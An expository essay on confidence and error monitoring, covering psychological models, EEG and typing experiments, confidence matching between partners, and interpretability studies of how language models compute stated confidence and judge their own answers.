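Evidence processed after a choice can make the confidence rating disagree with it, even if the brain keeps only one running total of the evidence. Some psychologists think confidence requires little more than this total. On their first-order account, confidence is how strongly the evidence favoured the chosen answer. On the second-order account, the brain uses a partly separate process to evaluate its choice, much as it might judge someone else's.

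### One reading or two

The observer in the earlier dot example is the simplest first-order case. The sign of a single number, x, determines the answer, and the distance of x from zero determines the confidence.

In *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, Fleming and Daw (2017) propose a second-order model in which one brain contains two noisy readings of the evidence, one used to make a choice and the other to judge whether the choice is right. It is as if the readings belonged to two people, an actor who says which way dots are drifting and a rater who judges whether the actor is right. Each person's reading averages −1 for leftward dots and +1 for rightward dots. The correlation between the errors in the two readings, ρ, depends on how much of the noise they share. A flicker on the screen affects both readings, but random activity in one person's brain affects only that person's reading.

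The rater knows the actor's answer but not the actor's reading. If the answer is "right", the rater's own reading is x, and both readings have a standard deviation of 1, the odds that the answer is correct are

$$e^{2x}\times\frac{\Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho x+(1-\rho)}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\right)}{\Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho x-(1-\rho)}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\right)}.$$

The first factor is the evidence about the dots' direction from the rater's reading. The second is the evidence from the actor's answer, which depends on how much more likely the actor was to say "right" if the dots were drifting right than if they were drifting left. The actor is correct 84% of the time in every row below.

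| Correlation (ρ) | Confidence in "right" if the rater's reading is 0 | Confidence in "right" if the rater's reading is −1 | Errors that get a confidence below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 42% | 57% |
| 0.6 | 69% | 34% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 29% | 13% |
| 1 | 50% | cannot occur | 0% |

A reading of 0 gives the rater no useful evidence, so the rater can rely only on the answer. If the two readings are independent, the probability that the answer is correct is the actor's overall accuracy, 84%. As the correlation between the readings rises, the answer adds less new information. When the correlation is 1 and the noise is equal, the two readings are identical and the model becomes first-order.

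If choice and confidence come from a single reading of the evidence, confidence can't be below 50% at the moment of choice, because the observer chooses whichever answer the reading favours. It can fall below 50% only once later evidence arrives. In the second-order model, the actor's reading can slightly favour the chosen answer while the rater's clearly favours the other, so confidence can be below 50% immediately, as it seems to be when people notice a slip as they make it.

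In the model, making the rater's reading noisier lowers the quality of confidence ratings. Tying it more closely to the actor's reading also lowers their quality, because a rater who makes all the same mistakes as the actor can't catch any of them. When the rater's reading is more precise than the actor's, M-ratio can exceed 1.

### A noisy copy

Medha Shekhar and Dobromir Rahnev argue that choice and confidence may rely on just one signal, with noise added when the brain reads confidence from it. This would be a simpler explanation of why people's confidence ratings usually fall short of what their choices would allow. Fleming and Daw mention a comparison by Maniscalco and Lau that supports this view. A model in which confidence came from a noisy version of the evidence for the choice fitted people's ratings better than models in which the two developed in parallel.

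A noisy copy has a correlation below 1 with the original reading, so it is a special case of the two-reading model, but it contains no new information about the dots. The original reading favoured the answer given, so an observer who understands this never has a reason to report confidence below 50%, even if the copy points the other way. An observer who takes the copy at face value will sometimes report 40%, but those answers will still be right more often than not. If people's answers are mostly wrong when they rate them below 50%, and no late evidence has arrived, the rating must include information that the choice lacked.

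An M-ratio below 1 is not evidence that confidence is computed separately from the choice. Values above 1 would be better evidence, and Fleming and Daw found many in data pooled from several studies. Maniscalco and Lau suspected that such values came from estimation error, which is plausible because M-ratio estimates vary widely when people do few trials.

### Neurons that carry both

Recordings from animals provided early support for the first-order account. In a 2009 experiment by Kiani and Shadlen, described in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, monkeys did the dot task with an optional sure reward and indicated their choice of direction by looking at one of two targets. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, a part of the cortex involved in eye movements, fire faster as evidence builds up for the target they respond to. *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence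 biases* reports that these neurons fired fastest when the monkey chose that target, more slowly when it took the sure reward, and slowest when it chose the opposite target. The same activity therefore indicated both the choice and how sure the animal was.

Kepecs and colleagues had reported neurons related to confidence in the orbitofrontal cortex of rats a year earlier. Researchers studying such signals often check whether confidence rises with stimulus strength after right answers and falls with it after wrong ones. Fleming and Daw show that first-order models, second-order models and a model with late evidence all produce this pattern, so observing it doesn't show which model is right.

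Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, found that shortly before a monkey reports its choice, the parietal neurons associated with the chosen target also carry information about whether the choice is correct. This is surprising because, in the accumulation model, the total evidence accumulated by that moment is the same for right and wrong choices.

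Experiments that interfere with the brain are hard to interpret. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* reports that silencing neurons that respond to motion temporarily shifted both choices and confidence. That fits a single signal, but both would also shift if the brain computed them separately from the same dots. Fleming and Daw support a separate confidence variable with an experiment that inactivated part of a monkey's pulvinar, a structure deep in the brain. The monkey took the sure reward more often but judged the stimuli just as well. It may only have become more cautious, since opting out more often doesn't by itself show that it was worse at telling good answers from bad.

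### Does confidence ignore evidence against the choice?

Suppose an image gives someone 5 units of evidence for a face and 3 for a house, and a second image gives 9 and 7. The difference is 2 both times. If people choose by the difference but base their confidence only on the evidence for what they chose, they'll be more confident about the second image without being any more accurate.

Peters and colleagues (2017) found a similar pattern in brain activity recorded while people classified images as faces or houses. According to *Paradoxical evidence weighting in confidence judgments for detection and discrimination*, activity related to both categories predicted what people chose, whereas confidence is thought to give more weight to the evidence for the choice. Zylberberg, Barttfeld and Sigman (2012) had measured the same weighting in *The construction of confidence in a perceptual decision*,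 using small random fluctuations in a visual display.

*Paradoxical evidence weighting in confidence judgments for detection and discrimination* also points out a flaw in the comparison. Researchers label evidence as "for" or "against" only after they know the choice. If someone looks only for faces and says "house" when they don't find one, face-related evidence counts for their choice when they say "face" and against it when they say "house". Averaged over trials, evidence for and evidence against will both appear to affect their choices, although they never considered the houses. People may therefore weigh the two less evenly when choosing than it seems.

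The bias isn't universal. In *How disconfirmatory evidence shapes confidence in decision-making*, Boldt, Sun and Desender (2025) reanalysed nine datasets in which 176 people in total judged the average colour of eight shapes. Participants' confidence depended too much on the shapes that conflicted with their choice. Boldt and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to discount extreme values, which also affects the choices.

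If confidence neglects opposing evidence, it could still come from the same source as the choice. *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* trained an artificial neural network to make choices and judge its confidence in them, and the network learned to represent both with a single variable. People may also keep using the same stream of evidence for confidence after they stop using it for the choice. *Confidence controls perceptual evidence accumulation* (Balsdon, Wyart and Mamassian, 2020) found that when people couldn't control how much evidence they saw, they covertly stopped using new evidence for the choice at some point. *Separable neural signatures of confidence during perceptual decisions* builds on this finding, using sequences long enough for people to settle on an answer early and keep monitoring the evidence to judge their confidence.

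### What the answer adds

Unlike a plain first-order model, the second-order model predicts that giving an answer should change how confident people are in it, because the answer is a clue to a reading they can't otherwise see. Ratings given after the choice should separate right from wrong answers better than ratings given before it, and should be lower on average.

Fleming and Daw found support in an experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues, in which people decided whether a word solved an anagram they had studied. Their confidence ratings were more accurate when they made the decision before rating their confidence. Confidence was also lower in that order, but the difference was not significant. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports that metacognitive efficiency was better when people could use information about their own action in two experiments, and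 that confidence was lower in one of them.

Rating confidence after the choice also allows more time for processing, which could produce much of the benefit. Fleming and five colleagues partly avoided this problem by applying a single magnetic pulse to the premotor cortex, which prepares movements. The pulse lowered people's confidence in right answers when it favoured a different action from the one they took, and raised confidence when it favoured the same action. Accuracy didn't change either way. I find this the most persuasive human evidence for the second-order account, because the pulse altered information about the action without changing the evidence about the stimulus.

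### Disrupting the prefrontal cortex

If a separate brain area computes confidence, disrupting that area should impair confidence and leave choices intact. In 2010, Rounis and colleagues reported this pattern after applying rapid bursts of magnetic pulses to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain. People's confidence ratings tracked their accuracy less well, even though the researchers kept the task equally hard for them.

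Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues (2017), in *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex*, couldn't replicate that finding. Their first experiment compared separate groups who received stimulation to the prefrontal cortex, the parietal cortex or a control site. Their second tested the prefrontal cortex by comparing each person with themselves, which removes differences between groups. Neither experiment found any impairment. After a critique by Ruby and colleagues, they said in *Response to Ruby et al* that they weren't ruling out a role for the prefrontal cortex. They suggested that the area might adapt to the pulses within seconds, or that safe doses might be too weak to affect such a subtle task.

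Later results haven't settled the matter. *Perceptual metacognition of human faces* compared stimulation of the lateral prefrontal cortex with stimulation of an area that processes touch, in the same people, and concluded that the lateral prefrontal cortex does play a causal role. Martin, Lane and Hsu (2022), in *Prefrontal-Parietal-cTBS Effects on Metacognitive Awareness*, still described the stimulation evidence as inconsistent when they planned their own test. In *Prior Expectations Bias Confidence Judgments Through Parietal Alpha‐Band Modulation*, 44 people received parietal stimulation and 44 received a sham version. The real stimulation reduced the effect of expectations on people's confidence without reducing how well their confidence tracked accuracy.

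Evidence from brain damage is firmer. Fleming and Daw cite patients with damage to the front of the prefrontal cortex whose confidence separated right from wrong answers less well, even though their accuracy on the visual task was normal. But this finding fits both accounts, because damage to an area that only passes on a copy of the evidence would also make confidence ratings worse without affecting choices.

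### Where a language model computes its stated confidence

Researchers have to infer from people's behaviour whether there is a separate computation of confidence, but in an open-weight language model they can look for one and change it. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) did this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly with Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions. In their version of the first-order account, the model's stated confidence just reflects the token probabilities of its answer.

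The researchers showed the model a question and the answer it had given earlier, then asked for one of ten confidence labels. The two positions in the prompt that mattered were the line break right after the answer and the colon at the end, where the model produces its label. A model like Gemma processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break can't depend on the request for a label, which comes later.

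The researchers first made a steering direction from the difference between 25 answers labelled "Almost certain" and 25 labelled "No chance". Adding it at the line break raised the model's stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered that confidence. Steering there worked best in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. Steering at the final colon worked best in layers 30 to 35, and steering at the token after the line break had no effect.

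They then replaced the answer with uninformative average activations, which reduced stated confidence to the lowest label. Restoring the original activations at the line break, in a single layer, recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring those at the next token recovered none. When a high-confidence question received the line-break activations from a low-confidence one, its rating fell. The reverse swap raised the low-confidence question's rating. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had smaller effects.

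Finally, they blocked parts of the model's attention, the mechanism by which one position takes in information from earlier ones. With a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, stopping the final colon from attending to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. Stopping the colon from attending to the line break changed about 21%. Stopping the line break from attending to the answer changed about 20%, at earlier layers. Information seems to flow from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

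Information about the answer also reaches the label by routes other than the line break. With the longer prompt, blocking all attention to the answer changed 70% of the labels, and 40% still changed when only the line break could attend to the answer. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, overwriting the line break had no more effect than overwriting the token after it, probably because the end of the reasoning trace contained the same information.

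### Is it a second opinion?

These interventions show where the signal is, but not what it contains. Kumaran and colleagues summarised the answer's token probabilities in six ways, including their average, minimum and variance. Together, these explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, and activations at the line break explained a further 38%. The researchers conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, as a second-order account would predict.

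The result rules out a simple readout of those six numbers. But the probability of one wording is a poor summary of the evidence behind a free-text answer, because the model may have split its probability between several ways of saying the same thing. Agreement across sampled answers, or the probability that the answer is true, would be a fairer comparison. The extra 38% could also have little to do with correctness. It might reflect a tendency to express high confidence on certain topics, whereas in the Fleming-Daw model the second reading must carry information about the world that the first doesn't.

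In the published figures, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71 for correctness, average log-probability had 0.75, and the two correlated at 0.29. If both followed bell curves, a rough calculation gives a correlation of only about 0.2 between their errors and an AUROC of about 0.79 for the best combination of the two. So on trivia questions, stated confidence probably adds a little information about correctness beyond log-probability, but this may not hold elsewhere. In Kumaran's later study of commitment, the part of stated confidence that token probability couldn't explain was typically no better than chance at separating right from wrong answers.

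The claim that the model forms this evaluation automatically *while answering* also goes further than the experiments, which directly show only that Gemma evaluates an answer as it reads it, before any request for confidence. Kumaran and colleagues say that a supplied answer produces the same activations as one the model is writing, but that is true only if all the preceding text is the same. Here it wasn't, because the prompt that first produced the answers opened with the confidence instructions.

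These results appear to conflict with the abstention study, in which the same lead researcher decoded both token-probability and stated confidence just before Gemma answered. In this study, steering, restoring or overwriting activations at the last token before the answer had no effect on stated confidence. A probe at that token explained only about 20% of the variance in stated confidence, compared with about 75% at the line break.

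The two findings are compatible. A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. The abstention study also used multiple-choice questions, so Gemma could compare the options before answering. A trivia answer doesn't exist until the model has written it, though the model can represent beforehand how hard the question looks. Repeating the pre-answer interventions on multiple-choice questions would test this explanation.

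### Confidence before there is an answer

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue more strongly that models keep two separate signals. They tested Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each question, they measured how often the model was right in 50 attempts, and trained a probe to predict this from activations recorded before the model began to answer. A second probe predicted the model's stated confidence when it was asked only whether it could solve the problem. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy and 85% of the variance in stated confidence, but their directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04 (identical directions would have a cosine of 1).

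Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs but does not use it. However, perpendicular probe directions are weak evidence of separate signals. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two random directions are nearly perpendicular. Perpendicular directions can also carry the same information. If two groups of units always become active together, a probe that reads one group will be perpendicular to a probe that reads the other, but their outputs will always match.

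They anticipated part of this objection and compared a set of ten directions for accuracy with a set of ten for stated confidence. The strongest correlation between the two sets was 0.40. Removing the directions for accuracy left 96% to 99% of the probe's ability to predict stated confidence. Removing those for stated confidence left 72% to 96% of its ability to predict accuracy. These results support the view that the two are largely separate, though not completely independent.

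Their most striking result comes from a prompt that requested both a rating and a solution. The directions for confidence and accuracy, now calculated from the difference between high and low cases, had a cosine of up to +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but as low as −0.63 with the combined prompt. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that working on a problem distorts self-assessment. However, they told the model to give the rating first, and they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had reasoned about anything. The change in the activations must therefore have come from something about being asked to do both tasks rather than from the reasoning.

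They also used the accuracy probe to correct the models' stated confidence, steering the model on each question until the confidence it stated matched the probe's estimate. On mathematics problems, calibration error fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points in Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen. Steering is useful if a system must express its confidence in words; otherwise, it could show users the probe's estimate directly. The lower error doesn't show that the models became better at judging themselves, since the estimate came from a probe that the researchers had trained on the right answers.

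*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, changed models' internal confidence without necessarily changing how decisive they sounded, which is a different sign of separation.

The two studies of stated confidence are compatible because they measured different judgements. Miao and Ungar asked models whether they could solve a problem, while Kumaran and colleagues asked about an answer already written. A student can misjudge which exam questions she'll get right and still recognise a bad answer once she has written it. Training both of Miao and Ungar's probes at the line break after the answer would show whether the gap between accuracy and stated confidence narrows once the model has an answer to evaluate.

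## Can errors be registered without being reported?

People sometimes know they have hit the wrong key before they look at the screen. The second-order account explains this by saying that the brain evaluates a choice separately from making it. If so, the brain might also register mistakes that the person never reports. Psychologists have looked for signs of this in brain activity, eye movements and typing speed.

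### Two brain responses to a mistake

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record small voltage changes produced by the brain. The signal from a single mistake is hard to make out among other brain activity, so researchers align many recordings to the moment the person responds, average them separately for errors and correct answers, and compare the two averages.

Voltage measured on the scalp usually differs in two ways between errors and correct responses. The error-related negativity is a sharp dip over the front and middle of the head, about 80 milliseconds after the mistake. The error positivity is a slower rise further back, roughly 200 to 400 milliseconds after the mistake. The dip can start with the first muscle activity of the wrong response, too early to depend on seeing or feeling the result. A common explanation is that the brain finishes processing the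 stimulus, identifies the response it required, and compares that with a copy of the command already sent.

In *Error-related brain potentials are differentially related to awareness of response errors*, Nieuwenhuis, Ridderinkhof and colleagues (2001) tested which brain response goes with awareness of an error. They used a task in which people make many mistakes without noticing. Fifteen students had to look away from a circle that flashed on a screen, although a sudden flash tends to draw the eyes. A second later, they pressed the space bar if they thought they had looked towards the flash first.

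| | Correct | Reported errors | Unreported errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of trials | 79.9% | 7.4% | 11.2% |
| Time before the eyes moved | 323 ms | 194 ms | 200 ms |
| Time before the eyes turned back | – | 314 ms | 200 ms |
| Time before the eyes moved on the next trial, if correct | – | 349 ms | 321 ms |

The students failed to report about 60% of their errors, but their eyes turned back after 97% of all errors. The early negativity followed both reported and unreported errors, with no reliable difference in size. The later positivity was much larger after reported errors, and only these errors made the students slower on the next trial. Nieuwenhuis and his team concluded that the brain has two monitoring processes and that only the later one is associated with awareness. *Cascade of Neural Events Leading from Error Commission to Subsequent Awareness* (Dhar, Wiersema and Pourtois,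 2011) also found no positivity after unreported errors, in a task where people sometimes had to hold back a key press.

The two kinds of error differed in more than awareness, though. Unreported errors were smaller movements, and the eyes turned back about 100 milliseconds sooner. Part of the difference in positivity could come from how long the eyes moved in the wrong direction.

### Does the early response ignore awareness?

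A failure to find a difference among 15 people is only weak evidence that none exists. Ten years later, *Error Awareness Revisited*, by Wessel, Danielmeier and Ullsperger, tested two versions of the eye-movement task with 17 people each. In both, the early negativity was smaller after unreported errors than after reported ones, even though the second version copied the timing and layout of the 2001 experiment. In the first version, people's hearts slowed only after errors they reported, and their pupils widened more after those errors.

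The result isn't very secure either. Both differences only just reached statistical significance, and in the second version the negativity was no larger after reported errors (−1.2 microvolts) than after correct responses (−1.25 microvolts).

The two teams also collected reports differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. Nieuwenhuis's students pressed a key only to report an error, whereas Wessel's participants had to choose "right" or "wrong" every time. *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness* warns that an error-only button biases people towards reporting nothing, so errors they half noticed go unreported. Consistent with this, people reported about 40% of their errors in the 2001 experiment, but 62% and 68% in Wessel's two versions. If half-noticed errors produce a large negativity, adding them to the unreported group would hide a real difference.

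*Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?* also questions the "prevailing dogma" that the brain registers errors people are unaware of. Shalgi and Deouell had people judge whether they had made an error and then bet on that judgement. Overall, the negativity was as large after unreported errors as after reported ones. But when confident participants bet heavily that a wrong response was right, the negativity was no larger than after a correct response. Participants may therefore have suspected some of the errors they didn't report, but needed to be more certain before saying "error".

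Whether the brain registers an unnoticed error also depends on why the person didn't notice it. The students in Nieuwenhuis's experiment knew what they should have done but not always what their eyes had done. In an earlier experiment by Scheffers and Coles, the letters were hard to see, so people could be wrong about the correct response. The negativity then followed what people believed. It was large after correct responses they were sure were wrong, and small after errors they were sure were correct. Comparing the actual response with the required one can't reveal an error if the brain has misread the stimulus.

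In 2013, Lucie Charles and colleagues flashed a digit and masked it so that people often didn't see it. The early negativity appeared only when people saw the digit, but when they didn't, they could still judge better than chance whether they had made an error. Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity*, studied a related case, in which people can recognise an error without knowing the correct response. For example, someone who knows that the letters around a hidden target always call for the wrong key can tell that pressing that key was a mistake. Earlier work had found that such errors produce the later positivity but not the early negativity.

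So people can judge their errors without the early negativity, and it may not occur after errors they truly didn't notice. That makes it a poor test of whether the brain has registered a mistake.

### A graded signal

In 2015 Annika Boldt and Nick Yeung asked people to rate each choice on a scale from "certainly wrong" to "certainly correct", instead of just reporting errors. According to *Understanding neural signals of post-decisional performance monitoring*, the later positivity grew almost steadily as people became more certain they had made an error. A signal of uncertainty alone would have been largest in the middle of the scale. A classifier trained on EEG recorded after the choice to tell errors from correct responses could also predict finer differences in confidence.

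*An Automatic Domain-General Error Signal Is Shared across Tasks* reports that such patterns can carry over between senses. Activity after errors in a fast visual task helped predict accuracy and confidence in a later task with sounds.

If the positivity is graded, "reported" and "unreported" errors may lie on either side of a cut-off on one scale, as "seen" and "unseen" stimuli do in the detection model of blindsight. Nieuwenhuis and his team found a small positivity even after unreported errors, and suggested that the students had been partly aware of some of them. A student could then leave an error unreported because they were only, say, 40% sure of having made one.

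### Fingers and screens

A cut-off can't explain what Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump found in skilled typists in 2010. Their computer secretly corrected some of the typists' errors on the screen and inserted errors into some words they had typed correctly.

| What the fingers typed | What the screen showed | What the typist reported | Typing speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| An error | The correct word | Correct | Slower |
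| The correct word | An error | An error | No slowing |

The typists accepted blame for the inserted errors and took credit for the corrections. Their fingers slowed after the errors they had really made, but not after the inserted ones.

In most of the earlier experiments, one measure picked up less than another, which a strict criterion or a noisy report could explain. Here the two measures rank the same words in opposite orders. If both depended on a single error signal, a stricter criterion would make the typists report fewer errors of both kinds, but it couldn't make them report the inserted errors and miss the real ones. Logan and Crump concluded that typists have two ways of detecting errors, one sensitive to keystrokes and the other to what appears on the screen. The reports were good evidence about the screen and misleading only about what the fingers had done.

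People can also correct typing errors that they don't report. Pinet and Nozari (2022), in *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks*, had people type spoken words under time pressure and say after each one whether they had made an error, even if they had fixed it. In the first of two studies, people reported no error on 19% of the trials in which they used backspace. In the second, which had clearer questions, the share was 10%. When people who had used backspace but reported no error were then asked directly whether they had tried to correct something, they still said no on 61% of those trials.

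Pinet and Nozari argue that people hadn't just forgotten the unreported corrections, because forgetting should be most common for corrections in the middle of a word, and those didn't go unreported most often. But in the second study, people also claimed 825 corrections on trials where they hadn't touched the backspace key. Some corrections probably went unreported because people answered carelessly, so the unreported corrections are weaker evidence than the typists' slowing.

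### A language model checks its own answers

Language models, too, often fail to flag their mistakes when asked to check their answers. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B to give short answers to 7,227 trivia questions, each with a confidence label. In a second prompt, they showed the model its answer and asked whether it was correct, yes or no. In a third, they asked what the model believed the correct answer was.

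Gemma got 75.5% of the questions right. It endorsed 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Its sensitivity was reasonable (a d′ of 1.67), but it was strongly biased towards "yes". With the same d′ and a neutral criterion, it would have rejected about 80% of its wrong answers, but also about 20% of its right ones. Its verdicts would have been no more accurate overall, because right answers were three times as common as wrong ones.

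The researchers then tried to predict which wrong answers Gemma would reject when asked to check them. Its stated confidence and token probability together gave an AUROC of 0.715. A probe of its activations at the line break after the answer gave 0.958. That line break comes before the request to check, so Gemma's verdict was largely predictable before it processed the request.

Kumaran's team conclude that the model has more information about its own accuracy than it communicates, but this doesn't follow from the two scores. Every answer in the comparison was wrong, so the probe was predicting Gemma's verdict on each answer rather than separating right answers from wrong ones. To find errors that a model registers but doesn't report, researchers would need to train a probe on correctness and test it on the answers that the model endorsed.

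The models' later answers were closer to the human evidence. When asked for the correct answer, Gemma changed 27% of the wrong answers it had endorsed. Qwen 2.5 7B, the other model in the study, changed 17.3% of the wrong answers it had endorsed and only 0.7% of the right ones. Qwen was therefore more likely to revise wrong answers than right ones, even though it had said "yes" to both, much as the students' eyes turned back from errors they didn't report. However, the information that distinguished wrong answers from right ones may not have been available when the model said "yes". The first prompt forbade reasoning, while the last let the models write at length, so they may have found some errors only by working through the question again.

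Predicting which revisions would succeed was much harder. Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the new ones were right. The behavioural signals did no better than chance (AUROC 0.475), and the probe reached only 0.614. The probe did better, at 0.81 to 0.86, when the wrong answers came from GPT-4o instead of Gemma. But Gemma had already answered most of those questions correctly, so the probe may mainly have been detecting the questions Gemma couldn't answer.

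### Decodable information and used information

Kumaran's team tested whether Gemma uses the information a probe can read by applying the replace-and-restore test from the study of stated confidence to the checking prompt. Replacing the answer cut Gemma's d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. They then restored one position and one layer at a time. In a separate test, they left the answer intact and overwrote the activations at a single position. Probes could predict the verdict at all five positions below.

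| Position in the prompt | Best d′ after restoring it | Effect of overwriting it |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the answer | 1.23 | d′ fell as low as −0.21 |
| Line break after the answer | 0.89 | None |
| Next token | No recovery | None |
| Nine tokens after the line break | No recovery | None |
| Last token of the prompt | 1.25 | d′ fell to 0 |

At the third and fourth positions, a probe could predict the verdict, but neither intervention changed it. The probe results alone could not have distinguished these positions from the others.

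Overwriting isn't decisive by itself, because it also had no effect at the line break, where the last token of the answer seems to carry the same information. When the researchers overwrote both in layer 27, d′ fell to 0.31, compared with 0.82 when they overwrote only the answer token. The two positions where overwriting had no effect might also share information, since the researchers didn't overwrite them together. But restoring either of them recovered none of the lost sensitivity, while restoring the line break recovered about three quarters of it.

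EEG can also pick up information that the brain doesn't use, and researchers can't restore or overwrite a person's brain activity one position at a time. The students in the 2001 experiment showed a full early negativity after unreported errors, but they didn't slow down on the next trial. Earlier studies also suggested that the negativity doesn't help correct the error. As far as anyone could tell, the signal had no effect on what the students did.

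There is better evidence that people use whatever the later positivity reflects. *Confidence predicts speed-accuracy tradeoff for subsequent decisions* links it to how much evidence people require before their next decision. Desender, Murphy and colleagues (2019), in *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making*, found that a brain signal recorded after a first choice predicted whether people would ask to see more evidence. These are correlations, so something else could drive both the signal and the behaviour. The typists' slowing is itself a change in behaviour, so showing use there doesn't require linking a brain signal to behaviour.

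## How do audiences and training pressures change stated confidence?

The typists who took the blame for inserted errors were reporting what they believed, but people can also know how sure they are and tell others something different. A surgeon who privately gives an operation a 70% chance of success may sound certain to a frightened patient and doubtful to a colleague. Psychologists distinguish the private confidence a person feels from the public confidence they express, which can depend on who is listening.

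### Matching a partner

When two people decide something together, they often follow whoever sounds surer. This works only if both use the confidence scale in the same way. In 2017, Dan Bang and colleagues reported that pairs handle this problem by confidence matching, adjusting their ratings until one person expresses certainty and doubt about as often as the other. In *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, both people first answered alone and then saw each other's answer and rating.

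An invented example shows when matching helps. Ann and Bea each see a stimulus clearly half the time and poorly the other half, independently of each other. They adopt the answer with the higher confidence rating and toss a coin if the ratings are equal.

| | Ann's accuracy (clear view, poor view) | Bea's accuracy (clear view, poor view) | Pair's accuracy if Bea always sounds surer | Pair's accuracy if their ratings match |
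|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ability | 90%, 60% | 90%, 60% | 75% | 82.5% |
| Bea is an expert | 70%, 50% | 95%, 85% | 90% | 79% |

In the first row, matching lets the pair use a clear view whenever either of them has one. In the second, Bea is right 85% of the time even with a poor view, while Ann is right 70% of the time with a clear one. Matching still makes the pair follow Ann when she has a clear view and Bea has a poor one, so they would do better to ignore Ann.

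People also tend to treat unequal partners as equals when they weigh each other's opinions. Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015) tested this with a perceptual task in Denmark, Iran and China in *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*. Partners gave each other's opinions nearly equal weight whatever their real difference in ability, even when feedback showed them the difference or when they could earn money by being right together.

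In the dot model, giving two people's evidence equal weight can make them less accurate together than the better one is alone. If their noise is independent, their joint sensitivity is $(d'_1+d'_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Two people with a d′ of 2 are each right 84% of the time alone and 92% together. If one has a d′ of 2 and the other 0.5, they are right 81% of the time together, which is worse than the better one's 84% alone. *Making better decisions in groups* suggests that people may accept this loss of accuracy to avoid conflict or to share responsibility for difficult decisions.

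### From private to public confidence

In *Private–public mappings in human prefrontal cortex*, Bang, Ershadmanesh and colleagues (2020) gave people a reason to misstate their confidence. Twenty-eight participants judged which way dots were drifting, then learned which of four partners they had on that trial. All four partners were simulated and as accurate as the participant, but some usually reported higher confidence than others. The participant then rated their confidence from 1 to 6, and the more confident answer became the pair's answer. The best strategy was therefore to match the partner's average confidence.

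Participants gave higher confidence ratings when the motion was stronger and when their partner was usually more confident. The two effects were about 1.3 and 0.9 standard deviations across participants, calculated from the published t-values. Participants chose a direction before learning who their partner was, so the partner couldn't affect their response time on that trial but could still change the rating they gave.

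The researchers scanned participants' brains during the task. They used the strength of the motion and the response time to estimate the rating each person would have given without a partner. Activity in three areas at the front of the brain tracked this estimate of private confidence. In one of them, the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, activity also tracked the rating the person actually gave, a few seconds later. Another, the lateral frontal pole, was more active with the partners who called for the largest adjustments. Its activity was more closely coupled with the cingulate's when the rating was further from the private estimate.

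Bang and colleagues conclude that the frontal pole helps convert private confidence into a public report. The scans show only correlations, so they can't establish that the conversion depends on this area. The estimate of private confidence also excludes the partner's influence by design, so it can't show whether a confident partner made people *feel* surer.

If the conclusion is right, it offers another explanation for why damage to the front of the prefrontal cortex makes confidence ratings less informative. A patient might still feel appropriately sure or unsure but convert that feeling into a number inconsistently across trials.

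### Does private confidence shift too?

Friedemann, Bang and Yeung, in *Normative and Informational Confidence Matching*, looked for changes in private confidence by letting people act on it. In two experiments, with 29 and 59 participants, people made a perceptual judgement and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. On a third of trials, they could then look at an easier version of the stimulus before making a final decision. The only penalty for looking was the extra time, so declining suggested that they already felt sure. On the other trials, they saw a simulated partner's answer and confidence rating. One partner's confidence averaged 67% and the other's 92%, although both were right about 80% of the time.

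Each participant did two versions of the task. In one, the more confident answer counted for both partners, and participants learned after every trial whether it was right. The other had no joint answer or feedback, and participants earned more when their confidence was accurate.

| Version | Rise in ratings with the confident partner | Effect of the confident partner on declining a second look |
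|---|---|---|
| Joint answer, with feedback | 7.4 and 7.5 points | Slightly less often (p = 0.25 and 0.41) |
| No joint answer, no feedback | 4.5 and 5.7 points | More often (p = 0.09 and 0.10) |

In the joint version, people seem to have changed their stated confidence but not how sure they felt. At the same stated confidence, they declined a second look more often with the modest partner, as we'd expect if they were understating their confidence to that partner. When people get no feedback, a partner's confidence is a clue to how hard the task is, so it could reasonably change their private confidence too.

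The evidence that it did is weaker than the article's summary suggests, because neither experiment's result was significant alone. But the samples were separate, both results went in the predicted direction, and combining them gives a p-value of about 0.02. The test of whether the partner's effect on second looks differed between the two versions was also borderline. It gave p = 0.08 in the larger experiment. For the smaller one, the article reports "p < .01", but the reported F of 4.8 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04.

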